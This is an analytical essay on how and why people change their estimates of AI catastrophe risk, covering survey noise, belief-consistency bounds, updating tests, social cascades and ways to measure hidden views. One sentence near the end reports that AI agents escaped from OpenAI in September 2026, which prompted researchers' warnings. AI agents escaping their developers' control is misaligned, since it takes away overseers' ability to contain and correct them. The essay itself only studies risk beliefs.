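Kestin and Soares asked the same people twice to estimate the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, but only about an hour apart. In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin, a physicist there, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 answered anonymous surveys both before and after. Of these, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

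The share who put the risk at 40% or more rose from 57% to 65%, or from 51 people to 58. If 40% is the threshold, the pessimists had a net gain of seven. Kestin and Soares don't say how many people crossed in each direction, but only six lowered their estimates, so at most six crossed downwards and between seven and 13 crossed upwards. In total, between seven and 19 people changed camps that evening, or 8% to 21% of participants.

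That is high compared with the 2023 project, but the audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone. The median estimate was around 50% before Soares spoke, so many people were already close to the threshold. They also had to assume, when answering, that AI companies would go largely unimpeded. Some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, and nobody asked them again a month later.

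The rate also depends on how familiar people are with the subject. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it raised their estimates. None of the ten who called themselves experts did, and two of them lowered theirs.

### How errors create false switching

Even when a survey asks the same people twice, their answers can differ without a change of view, because people misread questions, tick the wrong box or guess differently on a different day. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that p(doom) figures don't come from any validated model or method and may be no more than guesses. If so, someone could give 8% one spring and 12% the next without having learned or reconsidered anything.

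Suppose nobody changes camp, but each of two surveys puts a random 5% of people in the wrong one. A person seems to have switched if exactly one of their two answers is wrong, and the probability of that is

2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%

In the group of 1,000 researchers, 50 actually switched camps. The two surveys would record about 45 of them as switchers, along with about 90 of the 950 who did not switch, so about two-thirds of the recorded switchers would not have changed their minds.

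If the true rate of switching is s, the observed rate will be 0.095 + 0.81s. A researcher who knows the error rate can therefore calculate the true rate from the observed one. Here, an observed rate of 13.6% would imply a true rate of about 5%. Nobody has measured the error rate for questions about AI catastrophe. That would require asking people the same question twice within a week or two, before many of them have a reason to change their minds.

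A researcher could also ask everyone twice at the start of the period and twice at the end, then count only those who gave one answer both times at the start and the other both times at the end. Someone who never moved would then need two errors in the right places to look like a convert, which has a probability of

2 × 0.95² × 0.05² = 0.45%

This assumes that errors are independent and equally likely for everyone. In practice, people near the threshold are most likely to cross it by accident, and they may do so more than once.

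The expert panel's figures may contain a lot of this noise. Even if nobody's opinion had changed, random variation in each forecast with a standard deviation of about 0.63 of a level would have left about 26% of the participants more than one level from where they began. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the rise in the averages, because random variations tend to cancel out.

### Signatures on public letters

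Public letters seem to offer a way around the lack of panel surveys, because each has a date and a list of names. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed the May 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They included Hinton, Bengio and Altman, and NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* also names Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind. A researcher could count the signatories who have since withdrawn their support.

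A count of public retractions would probably be far too low. Suppose 300 people sign a statement and 30 of them later stop believing it. Retracting takes effort and invites questions, so perhaps only one in 20 would do it publicly. The chance that nobody retracts is then 0.95³⁰, or 21%, even though a tenth of the signatories have changed their minds. A signatory's silence is therefore poor evidence that they still believe the statement.

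Someone could also leave the pessimist camp and still agree with the statement, since a person who puts the risk at 1% might want governments to reduce it. In a July 2023 poll that Kestin and Soares cite, 70% of American voters agreed with the statement. Before the talk at Harvard, 93% of the audience agreed with it, although 43% put the risk below 40%. Someone who signed a letter asking for a policy, such as the 2023 call to pause work on the most powerful systems, may have given up on the policy without becoming less afraid.

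Journalists regularly ask Hinton, Bengio and Altman what they think now, but hardly anyone asks the less famous signatories. A proper study would send everyone on the list the same question and record the views of those who didn't reply as unknown.

### Comparisons with politics, religion and science

Researchers who study party loyalty or religion have an easier task, because most people can name their party or faith, and researchers can ask them about it repeatedly in panel surveys. Even in those fields, a switching rate means little unless the period it covers is given. Some studies compare a person's present religion with the one they grew up in, so the switch could have happened at any time over several decades. If 30% of a group switched over 30 years at a constant rate and nobody switched back, only about 1.2% of those who had not yet switched would have done so each year.

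Such rates are at best a rough guide to how often people change sides on AI. People often inherit a party or a religion from their parents, but few had any opinion about AI catastrophe before 2023. Elections regularly prompt voters to reconsider, while a new AI model or a break-in can come at any time. People can also become much more worried about AI without adopting a new label, so the change is harder to see than a change of church.

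Scientists who disagree about a theory may be a closer comparison. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), 34% of 29 scholars from 13 projects, or about ten people, reported a change of belief. Even if the 29 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 20% to 53%. The sample wasn't random, because only 29 of the 87 people contacted took part, and nobody who had abandoned a project replied.

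The question was also imprecise, because it asked whether "either of you" had shifted, so a scholar could answer yes if only the opponent had. Five scholars complained that their opponent had not shifted enough, and none said the results favoured the opponent's view over their own.

None of the 29 reported giving up their own theory for the opponent's, which would be the closest equivalent of changing camp. One of the neutral arbiters said, "I don't think I have seen anybody entirely change their mind", but added that the results so far had not called for it. The rate in this small study is therefore about a third if any shift counts, but zero if only a change of sides counts.

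## What switching rates can show about social lock-in

Social lock-in means staying in a camp because of ties such as friends, employers and reputation, or because of filtered information, when the evidence alone would lead the person to switch. Few people have publicly changed camp, and in the 2023 forecasting project nobody clearly did so in eight weeks of argument. A low rate of switching is evidence of lock-in only if people without those ties would switch more often, and many of them would hardly ever switch.

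### How often a consistent person should expect to convert

A consistent forecaster doesn't expect their estimate to rise or fall on average, and a bet shows how strictly this rule limits conversions. Imagine a ticket that pays $100 if AI causes a catastrophe by 2100. Someone who puts the chance at p should value it at p × $100. They could plan to sell it if their estimate ever reached a higher figure q, when it would be worth q × $100 to them, and otherwise to keep it. If c is their chance of ever reaching q, the plan is worth at least c × q × $100 today. Selling later at a fair price can't make the ticket worth more now, so c × q can't exceed p, and

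c ≤ p/q

The median sceptic finished the 2023 project putting the chance of catastrophe at 0.12%. By that estimate, the chance that this person will ever reach 10% is at most 0.12/10, or 1.2%. Most of those conversions would also be false alarms, since someone at 10% still sees a 90% chance of no catastrophe.

The same rule applies to falls if we use the chance of no catastrophe. Someone whose estimate of catastrophe falls from 20% to 1% has raised their estimate of no catastrophe from 80% to 99%. The probability of such a fall can be as high as 0.80/0.99, or about 81%.

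| Estimate today | Highest consistent chance of ever reaching 10% | Highest consistent chance of ever falling to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 1.2% | already below |
| 5% | 50% | 96% |
| 20% | already above | 81% |
| 50% | already above | 51% |
| 99% | already above | 1% |

A pessimist at 99%, such as Yampolskiy, should therefore expect to convert about as rarely as a confident sceptic.

These figures are upper limits, and they cover every forecast a person will make until 2100. Someone at 20% could reasonably stay there for decades if they expected no decisive evidence before superintelligence arrived. Their stability would be more suspicious if they had expected the evidence of the next few years to settle the matter, but didn't change their forecast when it came.

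If confident sceptics are consistent, few of them should become much more worried. Of 1,000 people at 0.12%, no more than 12 on average should ever reach 10%. If 300 did, either their first estimates were too low or something had happened that they all thought very unlikely. The rule can't show whether 0.12% was a sensible first estimate, because a person might have copied it from friends and still be consistent in expecting to keep it.

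### Worry that people could have predicted

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in May 2023 that many people break this rule when they think about AI. They expect models to get much better, and then become far more worried when a better one arrives. His example is GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. Someone is 80% sure that it will be frighteningly capable, and would put the chance of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate should already be

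0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

A distant danger feels unreal, so people may put the risk from AI at 10% now and jump to 50% later, even though nothing has happened that they didn't expect.

Carlsmith had made a similar mistake. In 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would develop sufficiently advanced AI agents by then at 65%. Together these figures implied that he would put the risk at only about 8% once such agents existed. On reflection, he expected to be much more worried than that, and he soon more than doubled his original estimate. By the p/q rule, he should have thought the chance of such a large increase was less than 50%.

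Someone with consistent beliefs can still expect their view to shift in a particular direction. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace of AI Impacts with the example of a boat on a river. The people aboard see an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If the river is clear, they will see a sign saying so a mile before the point where the waterfall would be. They will probably see no sign, and their risk will then rise to 10%, though they will still probably survive. Similarly, someone who expects human-level AI and thinks it is probably safe should expect to grow slightly more worried as it approaches. They can consistently expect a rise from 8% to 10%, but not a rise to 50%.

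Carlsmith suspects that social barriers, such as embarrassment, tribal loyalty and status, are the main reason people don't change their minds fast enough. He gives no data, and social barriers don't seem to explain his own case. He had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, where people took AI risk seriously, so his colleagues were more likely to raise his estimate of the risk than to keep it low. He says he had accepted the argument but couldn't imagine the danger.

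Other people may change their views too little, also for reasons that aren't social. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. A sceptic whose views barely changed after GPT-4 might have been underreacting to strong evidence.

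Carlsmith also warns against applying the rule too strictly to tiny probabilities. Someone asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10⁵⁰ and, a moment later, one in 10⁴⁰. Their estimate has risen ten-billion-fold, but only because they guessed twice. The participant in the 2023 project who moved from one in a hundred million to one in a million may have done something similar.

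### Comparing movement with uncertainty

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019) devised a test that doesn't require anyone to judge what the evidence meant. They measure a belief's movement from p to p′ as (p′ − p)² and its uncertainty at p as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For someone who responds correctly to evidence, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

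The proof takes one line of algebra. Movement minus the fall in uncertainty comes to

(2p − 1)(p − p′)

and since a consistent person's p′ equals p on average, this difference is zero on average.

Seeing one person change their mind once isn't enough to tell whether their expectations were reasonable. One concerned participant in the 2023 project went from 60% to 30%, a movement of 0.3², or 0.09. Uncertainty fell from 0.24 to 0.21. The movement was three times the fall in uncertainty, which can look like an overreaction. But if the news had been equally likely to push the person up to 90%, the movement in that case would also have been 0.09, and uncertainty would have fallen by 0.15. The average fall across the two possibilities is 0.09, which matches the movement, as it should if the person's expectations were reasonable.

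Extremely large and frequent changes in someone's beliefs can be good evidence that they change their mind too much. If a person starts at 50%, updates correctly and eventually learns the answer, there is at most a 5% chance that the squares of their changes in probability add up to more than 5. Exceeding that total would take more than 20 swings of 50 percentage points each.

The path of one person's beliefs can't show that those beliefs move too little, which is the charge against people who are locked in. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without one makes an observer slightly more confident. Movement is measured as the sum of the squared changes in belief, and the squares of many tiny changes add up to almost nothing. The observer can therefore reasonably go from 50% to certainty with hardly any movement.

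Researchers can avoid this problem by averaging over many people and questions, but would still miss much of what lock-in involves. Someone who stays at 0.12% whatever happens passes the test, because neither their estimate nor their uncertainty changes. Someone who ignores an entire source of evidence, such as every paper on alignment, also passes if they respond correctly to the rest. The test is better at detecting people who give each piece of evidence too little weight, or who treat new evidence as support for what they already think, because their certainty grows too much for the amount their estimates have moved.

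The test can also detect the pattern that worries Carlsmith. When p is close to zero, (2p − 1)(p − p′) is roughly p′ − p, so a group of sceptics fails the test if its estimates rise on average.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their beliefs moved about 20% more than they should have. Most of these forecasters had probably not built careers or friendships around their answers, so the result may not carry over to AI.

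Nobody appears to have applied the test to forecasts of AI catastrophe. It would be difficult because everyone forecasts the same event and follows much the same news, so 1,000 forecasters don't provide 1,000 independent paths. Researchers could learn more from many separate questions about AI that will have answers within a few years.

### How a camp could hold its members

People can lose friends, status or income by changing camp. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, and Mechanize's founders angered people who had considered them allies. Someone with a lot to lose has a reason to search harder for flaws in the other side's arguments, as Bengio says he did to protect his view of his own work. Superforecasters would lose little by deciding the risk was 2% or 3%, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary pointed out, whereas employees of AI companies can lose a salary.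 But people with a lot to lose don't necessarily stay for that reason, since someone can have both a well-paid job at an AI company and a good argument for optimism.

Filtered information can mislead even people who have nothing to lose by changing sides. Suppose someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 10%, and the year brings ten relevant news stories, five that should double the odds and five that should halve them. After seeing all ten, this person would still be at 10%. If friends pass on all five alarming stories but only two of the reassuring ones, the odds rise eightfold, from 1:9 to 8:9, and the estimate reaches 47%. With the opposite filter, it falls to about 1.4%. Two people could therefore start with the same view, weigh every story they hear correctly, and still end up in opposite camps because they treat those stories as a fair sample.

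Other people do change their minds but keep quiet about it. Their beliefs are not locked in, because the evidence has moved them. But their camp can look united until they speak.

### Why a long calm can end in a burst

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, shows how much can depend on one person. He imagines 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others have started. One person needs nobody else, another needs one, another needs two, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting. But if someone who needs two other rioters takes the place of the person who needs one, the first person breaks a window and nobody joins in.

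The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would probably describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching a troublemaker. If people decide whether to voice doubts about AI in a similar way, employees at a company with one public defector could be as worried as those at a company with 100.

Granovetter's example exaggerates how fragile such chains are. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to the exact mix of people. If the person who usually waits for two rioters joins after seeing only one, the chain can start again. A camp's long silence is therefore somewhat better evidence of what its members think than the example suggests.

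Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used a related model to explain why revolutions surprise people. Each person weighs the social rewards of supporting one side against the discomfort of misrepresenting their own view. In one of his examples, a fifth of the population fully agrees with the opposition in private, yet nobody supports it in public because each would be the first to do so. A minor event that makes the opposition look larger can then persuade a few people to speak, which makes speaking easier for the next few. In September 1977, 16 months before Iran's monarchy fell, the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure. A revolution looks inevitable once it has exposed the hidden discontent.

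Kuran assumes that everyone finds it best to support one of the two parties. People with doubts about AI can also say they are undecided, as Gowers does, or take a position between the camps, as Buterin does. These options let doubts come out gradually, which makes a sudden collapse of either camp less likely.

A burst of conversions can also happen without any social influence, because people follow the same news. Suppose 1,000 sceptics each have a 1% chance of converting in the next ten years. If each would respond to a different event, about ten will convert, at various times. If all would respond to the same event, there is a 99% chance that nobody converts and a 1% chance that all 1,000 convert at once. Each person is equally open to persuasion in both cases.

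Kestin and Soares saw a mild version of this at Harvard. People answered their surveys anonymously, so they had little to gain socially by changing their answers. The average estimate still rose by six percentage points in one evening, and by 12 among those who had previously heard only a little about the subject.

Before the talk, people's estimates were not significantly correlated with their familiarity with the subject. Afterwards, people who were more familiar with it tended to give lower estimates, with a correlation of −0.25. This difference appeared that evening, but a researcher who surveyed people only afterwards might have thought that those who knew more had long been less worried, perhaps because of the people they spent time with.

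The warnings of September 2026 fit both explanations. Hubinger and Marks spoke up after Coxon did, which may have been a chain reaction like the one Granovetter described. But all three had just seen AI agents escape from OpenAI, so they may each have been responding to that.

### Did the company or the belief change first?

If social ties shape beliefs, people should tend to change who they associate with first and their opinions afterwards. Most known cases don't fit this pattern. Hinton and Barnett both formed the relevant opinion before changing jobs, and LeCun kept his after leaving Meta. But people may say the belief came first because it makes them look better, and someone planning to leave can start to think like their future colleagues before they resign.

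A stronger test would follow people whose social circle changed for reasons unrelated to their opinions. If a training programme in AI safety had more qualified applicants than places and chose among them by lottery, researchers could compare the p(doom) of those admitted and those turned away two years later. A gap would show that joining had an effect, though participants might have changed their minds because they learned better arguments, not only because they made new friends. Questioning them again after some had left the field would help separate these explanations, because beliefs that depended on the friendships should weaken as the friendships fade.

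### Do private answers differ from public ones?

A camp with many hidden doubters should look less united in an anonymous survey than in public. Coxon's account gives some evidence of such a gap at AI companies, since he said that researchers discuss fears among themselves that they don't express openly. But Kuran's explanation works best when people also hide their views from one another. If Coxon is right, those researchers already knew that others agreed with them and kept quiet in public for some other reason, such as concern for their jobs.

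Researchers can ask employees about hidden views without exposing anyone. The question might be whether their employer should stop training larger models. Each employee tosses a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so a "yes" doesn't show for certain what that person thinks. If 65% say yes, about 50 percentage points come from employees who tossed heads. The other 15 come from the half who answered truthfully, which means about 30% of employees think their employer should stop.

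People who hide their opinions from one another should also misjudge what their peers think. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports how well experts on AI research and policy predicted their peers' estimates of the share of citizens who will believe that digital minds exist ten years after the first one appears. They predicted a median of 53.9%, and the actual median was 57.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. These experts seem to have understood one another fairly well, but they had less reason to hide their opinions on this question than on extinction.

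Suitable data on AI catastrophe may already exist. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers of the 2022 tournament sometimes asked participants to predict their peers' forecasts and rewarded them for accuracy. If participants badly misjudged their peers on AI extinction, hidden disagreement would be a more plausible explanation for each group's stability.

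### One belief or the whole set?

Someone persuaded by an argument should change only the beliefs that depend on it, but a person who wants to fit in with new friends has a reason to adopt all their opinions. These include views that don't follow from any one argument, such as those on regulation, open-weight models and particular companies.

Most people who have explained their changes in detail kept some of their old opinions. Yudkowsky, for example, kept his distrust of regulation for years, and Constantin kept her sympathy for AI developers. Borretti changed more of his beliefs than they did, but he gives a separate reason for each change.

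This is some evidence that these people were following arguments, but people who publish careful accounts of their reasoning may be unusually independent. A person who decides that superintelligence is five years away instead of 50 has good reason to rethink regulation, their career and which research is urgent, so changing several opinions together doesn't prove conformity. Changes in opinions that the new evidence doesn't bear on would be a better sign of it, but researchers would need to ask about those opinions before anyone converts.

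### Why people expect to move with their peers

In the 2023 project, each group expected to learn most from whether its own peers changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute says this highlights how well social and intellectual groups can predict beliefs about AI risk, and it raises the possibility that motives other than finding the truth play a part. On that reading, participants expected to conform, and they would find it hard to leave a camp on their own but easy to leave with their peers.

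Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants trusted their peers to move only for good reasons. A sceptic might also move without listening to their peers, because they had all seen the same alarming event.

The sceptics' numbers slightly support this second reading. If the superforecasters moved from the tournament's median of 0.38% to 5%, their odds would be multiplied by about 14. The median sceptic in the 2023 project expected to respond by moving to 1%, which would multiply their own odds by about eight. The ratio between the two groups' odds would therefore grow, whereas someone who wanted to fit in would try to close the gap with their peers. This pattern is closer to what would happen if both groups saw the same evidence and the sceptics gave it somewhat less weight. The comparison is rough, because the two medians come from slightly different questions and the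 sceptics were predicting their reaction to a hypothetical change.

An experiment could separate the two readings more directly. Researchers could find a respected forecaster who raised their estimate after seeing new evidence and taking a job at a safety organisation. They would tell every participant the new estimate, then tell a random half about the evidence and the other half about the job. Participants who learn from their peers should respond more strongly if they hear about the evidence, while those who mainly want to agree with their peers should respond about equally in either group.
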